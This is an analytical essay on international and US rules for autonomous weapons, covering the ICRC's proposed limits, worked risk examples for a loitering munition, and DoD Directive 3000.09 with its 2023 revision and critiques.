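The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, its representative Laurent Gisel stressed in an Al-Monitor (2026) report on the campaign. Even the ban on targeting people would leave many people at risk. A munition that responds to the shape of a tank may kill the crew, but its target profile represents a vehicle. A weapon that homes in on handheld radios also responds to an object, but it will usually hit whoever is carrying the radio. The proposed wording does not settle whether such a signal "represents" a person.

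### How the limits are supposed to work

Each limit reduces a different source of uncertainty. A short mission leaves less time for the commander's information to become outdated, and a small area contains fewer things that could trigger a strike. A cap on engagements limits the damage if the commander has misjudged the situation. Restricting the weapon to certain situations keeps civilians out of its reach. The ICRC's examples are the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, a fenced military compound, and airspace closed to other traffic.

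Limits on time and area also make supervision more realistic. An operator may be able to watch one square kilometre closely for ten minutes, but could hardly watch a hundred square kilometres all day.

States have agreed to similar rules for other weapons. According to the ICRC, a 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban only if the weapon contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which must detect and engage a single target object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself.

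### The loitering munition in numbers

Case B, the munition that searches 100 square kilometres for armoured vehicles, shows how much the limits can matter. Every figure in this calculation is invented. Suppose there are 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the munition examines each one once, and it wrongly matches 1 per cent of them to its target profile. Suppose also that it can strike more than once. Then:

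expected mistaken attacks = vehicles per square kilometre × area × error rate = 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5

On average, the munition would make one mistaken attack in every two missions. If the commander cuts the area to 10 square kilometres, the rate falls to one in every twenty missions because the munition encounters fewer civilian vehicles, even though it is no better at recognising tanks.

A cap of one engagement limits the munition to one attack, but the risk that this attack is a mistake depends on what is in the area. If the intelligence was wrong and there is no armour in the 100 square kilometres, any attack will be a mistake. Assuming errors are independent, the chance that the munition wrongly matches at least one of the 50 civilian vehicles is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If there are two tanks in the area, the munition recognises each of them 90 per cent of the time, and it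 encounters all the vehicles in random order, the chance that its only strike hits a civilian vehicle is about 16 per cent.

A longer mission adds risk when new vehicles keep arriving. If 20 civilian vehicles enter the large square every hour and the munition examines each of them once, every extra hour adds an expected 0.2 mistaken attacks. Reducing the area helps less in this case, because traffic enters across the boundary, and a square with a tenth of the area still has about a third of the perimeter. If traffic crosses each kilometre of boundary at the same rate, about 6.3 vehicles an hour enter the smaller square.

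| Invented scenario | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km², no new traffic | 50 | 0.5 |
| 10 km², no new traffic | 5 | 0.05 |
| 100 km² for 2 hours, with new traffic | 90 | 0.9 |
| 100 km² for 12 hours, with new traffic | 290 | 2.9 |
| 10 km² for 2 hours, with new traffic | about 18 | about 0.18 |

Duration can matter even without new traffic, because a circling munition may examine the same vehicle repeatedly. If it examines each of the original 50 vehicles 12 times, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error each time, the expected number of mistaken attacks rises from 0.5 to about 5.7. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a munition that does not mistake a truck for a tank the first time will probably not do so later.

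The same method shows the value of a self-destruct mechanism. Suppose the munition searches the large square at an even pace over two hours and no new traffic enters. If the data link fails after ten minutes and the munition immediately disarms itself, it will have examined only about four civilian vehicles, and the expected number of mistaken attacks falls from 0.5 to about 0.04. The ICRC says that the weapon must stop functioning when it no longer serves the military purpose of the launch, but does not say that losing the link must trigger the mechanism. A two-hour timer might satisfy this wording while letting the munition search unsupervised for the remaining 110 minutes.

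### What mission records can and cannot show

An investigator could check several of the limits from mission records, which can show the boundaries of the search area, the times of launch and deactivation, the number of strikes and the target profile in use. This is easier than finding out whether an operator's control was meaningful. The absence of civilians is harder to check than these limits, because the weapon may have recorded a civilian vehicle as a tank. The investigator would need other evidence, such as aerial images or witness accounts.

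The ICRC proposes no maximum area, duration or number of engagements, so someone must still set the limits. A state could allow a munition to search 500 square kilometres for 24 hours and truthfully say that it limits both area and duration. Negotiators could put numbers in a treaty, as they did for cluster munitions, but an area that is safe on the open sea may be far too large near a town. If commanders set the limits for each mission instead, the standard depends on their judgement again.

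A weapon can also stay within tight limits while its target profile is wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the five civilian vehicles in the 10-square-kilometre area are excavators, and that 40 per cent of them match the profile because of their tracks and hot engines. The expected number of mistaken attacks is then 2, four times the figure for the original area, which was ten times as large. The mission records would still show that the munition kept to its area and time limit and used the approved profile.

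The ban on unpredictable weapons should prevent this, because a user who does not know that excavators can trigger the munition cannot predict its effects. But "sufficiently understood" raises the same problem as "meaningful", since someone has to decide how much understanding is enough. To apply the ban, a reviewer would need results from tests of the target profile against the kinds of civilian objects found in the area.

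Case A, the ship's defensive gun, meets the limits on targets, area and supervision, but might fail the limit on situations if the ship is in a crowded port or under a civilian air route. Case C, the targeting software, falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the analyst could approve 180 targets an hour without breaking any of these rules.

### Objections to limits on targets and missions

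Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. At the March 2026 session in Geneva, some delegations objected to concepts, especially human control, that do not appear in existing international humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards meet this century's challenges (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The ICRC said the text should add specific measures as well as restate the law.

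The objectors are right that some of the proposed limits would be new. IHL can allow an attack on a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, or on a hotel that houses their troops. The ICRC would not let an autonomous weapon select either target. This restriction would especially disadvantage forces fighting an enemy that travels in pick-up trucks instead of armoured vehicles.

The ICRC's reason is that such objects, like a requisitioned civilian vehicle, can regain their protection before the weapon strikes. The rule would not make the hotel or bridge immune from attack, because a person could still select either as the target of another weapon.

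Limits on time and area are a problem for states that want to attack mobile targets, because a missile launcher may stay hidden for hours and then appear anywhere in a large area. A commander may therefore want a munition that can wait for it. The ICRC acknowledges that proponents see military benefits in autonomous weapons, including faster targeting, the ability to keep attacking when the enemy jams communications, and larger numbers of weapons with fewer operators. Autonomous weapons could also deny an enemy access to an area without soldiers being there, which the ICRC compares to laying a minefield. It warns that greater speed may lead to a loss of control and escalation.

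The ICRC's rule on targets allows attacks on launchers, tanks and ships, all of which move. The remaining dispute is about how long and how widely a weapon may search for them. Without proposed figures for these limits, it is hard to say how much military advantage states would lose.

Supervision is also controversial. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, one delegation said that giving effect to human judgement throughout a weapon's operation contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in practice. This objection has less force against the ICRC's proposal, which requires supervision only as far as feasible.

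### The case for and against a ban on targeting people

Some proponents of autonomous weapons argue that they could be more precise than other weapons and better than humans at complying with IHL. If so, a ban on using them against people could lead to more deaths. The ICRC replies that people are responsible for following the law whichever weapon they use, so the comparison should instead be between people who choose specific targets and people who use a weapon without choosing them. In the ICRC's view, people who don't choose the specific targets always find it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack.

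This reply is convincing if the alternative is a weapon that a person aims at an identified target, but weaker if the alternative is shelling a whole area, since the gunners may not know whom they will hit either. The ICRC offers no measurements that would settle the question. In a campaign paper, the ICRC (2026) points out that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. But this does not show what autonomous weapons contributed to the devastation, or what would have happened without them.

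The main legal argument for the ban is that a target profile cannot capture the facts that make a person a lawful target. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack the thief during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but a thief who wants to sell the weapons for personal gain remains protected. A sensor could detect no difference between the two thefts. A white flag is also ambiguous, because France and Belgium regard it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC also warns that a swarm unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter.

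These arguments do not prove that every attack on people with an autonomous weapon would be unlawful. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such attacks would not carry a significant risk of violations. A state might reply that it would use these weapons only in a closed border zone with no civilians, but the weapons would still have to recognise soldiers who surrender.

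The case for a complete ban therefore also relies on ethics and on the risk that the weapons will spread. The ICRC argues that decisions to kill require human deliberation, partly because a person may choose not to shoot even when the law allows it. In its August 2026 working paper, it adds that police forces could adopt the weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire them.

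The ICRC thinks a ban would work best if adopted before the weapons are in use. States prohibited blinding laser weapons before anyone had fielded them, but they banned anti-personnel mines only after the mines were in use, and some military powers were reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries did. Both bans still allow similar weapons for use against objects, including anti-vehicle mines.

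There may be little time left to repeat the success with lasers. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except mines. However, some remote-controlled sentry guns already selected human targets and needed a person only to authorise fire, and companies had offered versions that could fire without authorisation.

Support for the ban extends beyond the ICRC. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that some observer states and organisations at a January 2026 consultation asked for an explicit prohibition. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call in December, three months after states agreed on their text in Geneva.

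## Appropriate levels of human judgment: the United States standard

United States policy also ties an autonomous weapon to a time and a place, but it lets commanders choose the limits. The policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which are intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

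In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still under way in late July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The 2023 text remains in force unless a newer version has since replaced it.

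### The core sentence, word by word

The phrase "designed to allow" places the duty on the people who develop the weapon. They comply if the finished weapon gives its users a genuine opportunity to exercise judgement, and a separate rule covers how users act on that opportunity. The military departments must also develop the doctrine, tactics and training that go with the weapon, so a munition with an excellent display but an untrained crew would fall short.

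The directive spreads the judgement over "commanders and operators" without specifying each one's share. The operator runs the weapon or the vehicle that carries it, while the commander may be far away and may have made their decisions hours earlier. A commander who chooses the target profile, area and time may therefore supply nearly all the judgement.

The phrase "appropriate levels" sets no threshold. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE, calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, domains of warfare and operations, and even between functions of the same weapon. Tan notes that the phrase has no formal definition and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague. In Tan's reading, the appropriate level depends on a calculation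 of risk based on what the weapon does, how much time there is to engage, where it operates and how it might fail. A reviewer could use these factors to decide what to examine, but not to determine how much judgment is enough.

"Judgment" is different from manual control. The working paper describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively approves the strikes it recommends, and so exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". Automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the wider situation. The phrase "the use of force" is also broad. A commander can exercise judgment over the use of force by deciding to launch a weapon, without knowing which objects it will hit.

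### No approval of each engagement

The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement. Autonomous weapons, by definition, engage targets without further human action, and the directive permits them if they meet its conditions. For many of these weapons, the conditions include approval by senior officials. The 2018 working paper calls the policy of permitting such weapons "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting. One use of autonomy listed in *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) is engaging specific targets that the user did not know of when activating the weapon.

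Some commentary describes a stricter policy than the directive sets out. According to the Lieber Institute's account of the American position, commanders and operators must be able to override the weapon when necessary, and informed human judgement must come before anyone authorises force. The first claim goes beyond the directive, which treats weapons with an override as only one type of autonomous weapon, "operator-supervised". The second is correct if authorising force includes launching an autonomous weapon, but wrong if it means approving every target. Misreadings are common enough that Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, set out to dispel myths about how Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders describe the policy.

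The directive contains two weaker requirements about stopping a weapon. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. For AI capabilities, the department's ethical principles require the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Neither requirement guarantees that someone can stop a particular strike in time.

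### Testing, limits and interfaces

Most of the standard's practical requirements are in the duties that surround its core sentence. Engineers must verify that a weapon's hardware and software meet their specifications and validate that they do the intended job. Testers must then try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its autonomy algorithms on new data. After the first operational tests, software changes require further checks that critical safety features still work, and the service that owns the weapon must monitor the weapon's surroundings for changes that call for more testing.

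The aim is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes unacceptable harm to others nearby. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability itself, but makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing their creation.

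Good testing also requires staff. The Pentagon's operational testing office sets the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met them. The Pentagon's latest budget request cut the office's proposed budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, along with any other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. This resembles the ICRC's limits on duration and area, but the ICRC would make such limits a legal obligation. Under the American rule, a large search area is acceptable in itself as long as the commander intended it and the weapon stays inside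 it.

The 2018 working paper connects this rule with changes in circumstances. If the warring parties negotiate a ceasefire after a commander authorises an attack, a strike on the authorised target could still be an unintended engagement. A time limit prevents that strike only if the limit expires first. Otherwise somebody has to tell the weapon to stop, which requires a working communications link.

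The directive's interface requirements are meant to help operators make informed decisions about engaging targets. A trained operator must be able to tell which actions the weapon will perform and which are left to a person, and must receive clear feedback on the weapon's status. Relevant personnel must also be able to understand, audit and explain the weapon's technology and data sources, but these may be engineers far from the fighting. An operator can know that the weapon is working normally and searching a given sector without knowing whether the vehicle ahead is a tank, and the directive does not list the facts about a target that the operator must see.

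### Training, lost links and appropriate care

The military departments must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgement. Their training and doctrine must also help commanders and operators understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The United States bases this emphasis partly on studies of the Patriot air defence system's accidental attacks on friendly aircraft, which found that operator error often caused the failures and that better training could prevent mistakes. The accidents are also evidence against relying on supervision, because the operators did not prevent them.

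The directive has no separate rule for lost communications. It lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the possible causes of failure, so designers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements when a link weakens or breaks. They could make the weapon return, disarm itself or wait for contact, or let it continue if tests showed that the risk was acceptable. The directive requires the weapon to stop or request input only if it can no longer complete its engagements as intended. If it has also lost its link, it can't request input, so it must stop.

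Losing the communications link matters more for two types of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon must not start choosing its own targets when the link fails, because it would then be operating as an autonomous one. An operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let operators stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon has failed. If operators cannot do this without the link, the weapon arguably does not meet the definition.

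The people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon have their own duty to use it "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Commanders must also use each weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing, training and approval. A commander therefore cannot take a munition tested over open desert and use it in a city on the grounds that its design allowed for judgement. Because "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as in the core sentence, the clearest limits on the user come from the law and the conditions in which the weapon was tested.

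### The argument for "judgment" over "control"

At the GGE's March 2026 session, over 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute. The United States opposed both. It has argued since at least 2018 that talk of "control" obscures what matters, which is whether weapons carry out their users' intentions.

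The United States bases its argument on the law of war. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper with the same title as the directive, calls that law a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Its *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) repeats the point for autonomy in particular. In the US view, the law already requires commanders, not machines, to make the judgements needed for distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control is only a means of putting these rules into practice.

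If the law already demands enough judgment, though, writing that demand into a treaty should place few new limits on the United States. Its delegates reply that "control" would go further than the law and could restrict legitimate military capabilities. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the law's existing demands are enough. Lawyers still disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins and whether a class of targets is specific enough to attack, and restating the law would not resolve either dispute.

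The United States also argues that no single threshold can fit every weapon and situation. In the Lieber Institute's example, a system that defends against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition in a city. This is a good reason to reject a universal rule such as "a person must approve every shot", but a weaker reason to reject "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because that wording already allows the level to vary. States could also agree on several thresholds, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, with different levels for defensive weapons and for attacks on people. The Lieber Institute analysis sees advantages in American flexibility but also recommends minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

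A related argument is that technology changes too fast for fixed standards, so states should exchange practices and review each weapon instead. Rapid change could make a detailed engineering standard obsolete within a few years. But a limit on how long a weapon may search, or a ban on targeting people, does not depend on the weapon's sensor or algorithm.

The third part of the argument is that automation can improve accuracy, so less manual control can carry out a person's intentions better. The United States points out that the Phalanx gun, the Aegis naval system and Patriot can strike incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. Hellfire and Javelin missiles steer themselves to targets that people have identified, and some artillery shells and anti-radar missiles sense programmed categories of target. The United States also cites an automatic system, unrelated to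 targeting, that takes over some Air Force aircraft when it detects an imminent collision with the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

These examples show that manual control is sometimes worse, but many supporters of meaningful human control agree. Roff and Moyes, for instance, accept that a machine may provide the timely intervention, and like the American paper, they reject a reflexive press of a button. Most of the examples also involve tasks where the correct result is easy to specify. A pilot almost never wants to hit the ground, and an incoming missile is almost always hostile. Deciding whether a vehicle in a town is a lawful target is harder, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for such attacks. It also cites Patriot as a success of automation one page before discussing the system's accidents.

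Finally, the United States maintains that people remain responsible for their decisions whichever weapon they use. Machines are not "intervening moral agents", so a commander cannot escape responsibility by handing a task to one. Critics, including Amoroso and Tamburrini, worry that courts may be unable to convict anyone for a strike that the commander did not foresee, though few would dispute the moral principle. The directive requires auditable technology but does not expressly require a record of why the weapon selected each target.

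The Lieber Institute bases another objection on the war in Gaza. Reports describe operators spending about twenty seconds on each target that Israel's Lavender system proposed, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. The people who approved those strikes remained formally responsible, but many did little more than accept the system's proposals. The case shows that a person can be responsible for a decision without having had the time to make it properly. It does not establish that American practice is the same, because Israeli systems and rules of engagement differ from American ones.

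In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". "Care" echoes the directive's duty of appropriate care, but "good faith" is not in the directive's core sentence and shifts attention to the user's honesty. An analyst who sincerely trusts faulty software acts in good faith, but the phrase does not specify how much checking the analyst must do to meet the requirement of care. The proposal also omits the directive's words "designed to allow", which place a requirement on developers, so on its own it would probably require less of manufacturers than the directive does.

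### The standard applied to the three cases

Case A, the ship's defensive gun, meets the standard fairly easily. American officials cite the Phalanx as a case where less human involvement may be more appropriate, and the gun counts as operator-supervised because a sailor is at the console. Most of the human judgement goes into the decision to switch the gun to automatic. To comply, the navy must test the gun against realistic raids, make the display show clearly when the gun will fire by itself, and train the crew to stop it. If the ship moves from the open ocean to a port under a busy air route, the navy would have to consider whether the gun needs further testing for the new surroundings.

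Whether Case B, the loitering munition that loses its link, complies with the directive depends on what its commander intended. "Armoured vehicle" is a general class of target, so under the directive the munition is autonomous and would need senior approval. If the commander intended it to search 100 square kilometres for two hours, with or without a link, then after the link fails it can still complete its engagements within that time and area, and the stop-or-ask rule does not require it to stop. But if the commander made the ability to recall it a condition of the mission, the munition can no longer meet that condition or ask for help, and it must terminate. An investigator would need to see the mission orders to know which outcome the directive required.

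The United States' examples of responsible use are more restrictive than this. In the 2018 working paper, an autonomous weapon stays inside an area that is a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, or responds to a signal that civilian objects generally do not emit, such as a particular radar frequency. A large square with civilian traffic is not a military objective, and an excavator may look like an armoured vehicle to a sensor. The commander in Case B would therefore need better evidence than these examples provide, but the directive does not limit autonomous weapons to such situations.

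The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover Case C, the targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for changing the definition so that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right. Tan also finds it unclear how the Pentagon's categories would apply to AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders.

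If the software is part of a weapon system, the directive treats it as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. An analyst who approves 180 targets an hour formally has that control, but may exercise the "little, if any, judgment" that American officials themselves criticise. The software may still satisfy the directive's core sentence. If it lets the analyst spend twenty minutes on a target but a commander demands an answer in twenty seconds, the commander is preventing judgement that the design allows. The breach would then be of the duty of care or the legal duty to verify targets.

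A draft defence bill would partly close this gap. The Arms Control Association reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text requiring the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The department would then have to make sure people use their judgement, as well as design weapons that allow it, so the commander's twenty-second limit would itself become a problem. The draft would also require weapons to allow supervision and intervention, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. In Case B, the supervision and intervention requirements would make 110 minutes of searching without a link harder to justify. The bill would still not set a numerical standard for "appropriate".

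## What the 2023 revision of the United States directive changed, and its use since

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. In its announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department attributed the update to new technology, its own reorganisation and a changed security environment, and said that "the core of the directive remains unchanged". That is true of the sentence on appropriate levels of human judgment and the definition of an autonomous weapon, but less true of the senior review, in which three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding (issuing them to troops for operational use). The revision exempted more weapons from that review and made it easier to request a waiver.

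### The two texts side by side

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | "human operator" | "operator" | Wording only |
| AI ethical principles | Absent | Weapons that use AI must be consistent with them | Clarifies an existing duty and adds a check at each review |
| Reviewers | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries | Vice Chairman and two under secretaries, one of whom differs between the stages | Same duty, different officials |
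| Exemptions | Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and platforms | Also remote defence of those sites, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Alters a duty: fewer weapons need review |
| Modified weapons | No specific rule | A substantially different version needs a new review | Clarifies when the duty applies |
| Working group | None | Supports the reviewers and advises the services on request | Clarifies the procedure |
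| Flowchart | None | Helps determine whether a weapon needs review | Clarifies the procedure |
| Waiver | Names three officials jointly and protects the legal review | Any one of four officials may request it, with no stated exception | Alters a duty: easier to set aside |
| Limits on engagements | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Alters a duty: stricter |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do | Alters a duty: weaker |
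| Lost communications | A design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No separate rule | Alters a duty: less specific |

The 2023 revision dropped "human" from "human operator" without changing the meaning. The Department of Defense had already defined an operator in 2012 as a person who operates a weapon system, and the 2023 glossary keeps that definition and extends it to platforms. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, confirms in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon is the same.

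In February 2020, the department adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to Scharre, it was unclear before 2023 how these principles related to the directive. The revision makes clear that they cover AI in weapons and requires the senior reviewers to check for consistency with them at both stages. It also adds a requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain a weapon's technology and data sources, whether or not the weapon uses AI.

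Scharre considers the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a specific group that an operator has selected, but the 2012 text never defined the term. A developer could have argued that all tanks of one model were such a group, so a munition that hunts for them would be semi-autonomous and exempt from review. The 2023 definition includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank.

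The revision made some requirements stricter. The 2012 text required weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions, and the revision applies the same requirement to the geographic area. Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons without limits in time and space, although commanders still set those limits. Reviewers must now also verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly.

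The change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" weakens the requirement. Under the old wording, a failure in the field plainly showed that testing had not ensured the weapon would function as anticipated. Under the new wording, testers can say after a failure that their confidence was sufficient on the evidence they had. The change can be defended as realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war.

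The revision also deleted a rule about lost communications. The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon would not select and engage new targets by itself if its link weakened or failed. The 2023 text partly covers this by requiring senior review of semi-autonomous weapons that have a mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. But it no longer specifically requires designers to guard against an unplanned switch to autonomous action, so they must now address that danger under the general duty to reduce failures to acceptable levels.

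### Who reviews a weapon, and which weapons are exempt

Under the 2012 directive, the same three officials reviewed a weapon before development and again before fielding: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The department split the acquisition job in two in 2018, so the under secretary for research and engineering now joins the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins the second. The policy under secretary still takes part in both, and the Vice Chairman has replaced the Chairman. All three officials at each stage must approve, so any of them can stop a weapon unless the department grants a waiver.

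Four categories of weapon are exempt under the 2023 text:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or platforms with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only materiel, meaning equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels and target only materiel
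- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against materiel.

The revision added the third category and widened the second. Scharre explains that the 2012 exemption applied only if the weapon was in the same place as people, who could then shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Under the revision, the weapon may be somewhere else on a network.

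Case A, the ship's defensive gun, was exempt in 2012 and still is. If the navy mounted the same gun on an uncrewed boat and supervised it from shore, the gun would have needed senior approval under the 2012 text but would not under the 2023 text. Scharre points out that the exemption for defending uncrewed craft also omits the condition that the weapon be for local defence against sudden or massed attacks. The gun on the uncrewed boat could therefore have a broader defensive role than the one on the crewed ship and still be exempt from review. Its targets must be materiel, but that includes a patrol boat with sailors aboard.

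The flowchart sets out these categories in order and adds no duties of its own. A programme manager first checks whether a previous approval covers the weapon or whether the weapon is intended only for semi-autonomous use, and then checks the other exemptions. A weapon that fits none of them goes to review, and must not go ahead if it fails.

The working group makes no decisions either. Its members are government employees and serving officers from the offices with an interest in the outcome, including lawyers, testers and staff from the department's AI office. They support the reviewers and, if a military service asks, advise it on whether its weapon needs review. A service could therefore classify its own weapon as exempt without consulting the group. To guard against this, the revision requires the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that department guidance makes programmes document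 each exemption. Scharre compares this to adding a box to tick, because under the old text a weapon could pass through acquisition without anyone asking whether it needed review.

### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 directive listed the three reviewers who could request a waiver, with "and" before the last. The 2023 version lists four officials with "or" instead, so one can apparently request a waiver without the others' agreement. The directive doesn't define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to publish it.

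The 2012 text also stated that a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 revision dropped that exception, but the legal review is still required. A waiver covers only the paragraphs on senior review, and a separate paragraph requires the military departments to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A waiver could therefore excuse senior officials from verifying that the legal review is complete, but would not excuse the service from conducting it. The duties to test the weapon and to design it for human judgment would also still apply. A waiver would remove the check by officials outside the programme who could refuse to approve the weapon.

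### Human Rights Watch's criticisms

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, agrees with the Pentagon that the revision did not radically change the policy. It considers this a missed opportunity, because by 2023 more than 70 countries wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. Its main criticism, that the directive bans no category of autonomous weapon outright, is correct. The exemptions for supervised defensive weapons do not cover weapons that target people, but those weapons can still go ahead with senior approval or a waiver. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the Central Intelligence Agency, the police or border forces.

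Some of the more detailed criticisms are weaker. Human Rights Watch objects that the revision replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official replied that the department's style guide rules out "shall". The 2012 text already used "will" for important duties such as testing, which supports the official's reply.

Human Rights Watch also objects to the removal of several references to "control". The official said the changes were made for technical accuracy, and that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. The main deleted phrase was about hijacking, or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which the new text covers as "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The directive also still requires "operator control" over the selection of targets by semi-autonomous weapons. The edits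 suit the American preference for the word "judgment" in Geneva, but they do not take any decision away from a person.

A third dispute is about "unintended engagement", which the directive aims to minimise. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the directive no longer covers unintended harm to civilians who were not the target. The Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the definition, and it does now seem to include a shot at the wrong object even if it causes no damage. Both versions also expressly include unacceptable collateral damage, which answers much of the criticism.

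The directive's exemption for local defence covers autonomous weapons that an operator supervises. The organisation describes it as applying to semi-autonomous systems, but supervised autonomous weapons choose their own targets, so the exemption is more permissive than the criticism implies.

### The loitering munition at each review

Case B, the loitering munition, fits none of the exemptions because it is lethal and offensive and searches for a general class of target. The service that wants it must therefore submit it to the under secretary for policy before formal development, which for most programmes begins after the preliminary design review. The table applies the directive's criteria to the munition.

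| Subject | What reviewers must verify before development | What reviewers must verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it in the planned way of using the munition | Demonstrations have shown that the display, doctrine and training allow it, along with appropriate care |
| Time and area | The munition is designed to finish within the intended limits, or to stop or ask for input | No separate item |
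| Non-targets | Its targeting logic and planned use account for trucks, excavators and other civilian vehicles | No separate item |
| Failures | The design reduces the likelihood and consequences of failures such as jamming or hacking | Protections are in place, and a monitoring regime can identify changes in surroundings, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct the munition quickly |
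| Crews | No separate item | Crews understand the munition's limits and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating it |
| AI, if the munition uses it | Plans exist to follow the ethical principles | Its use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

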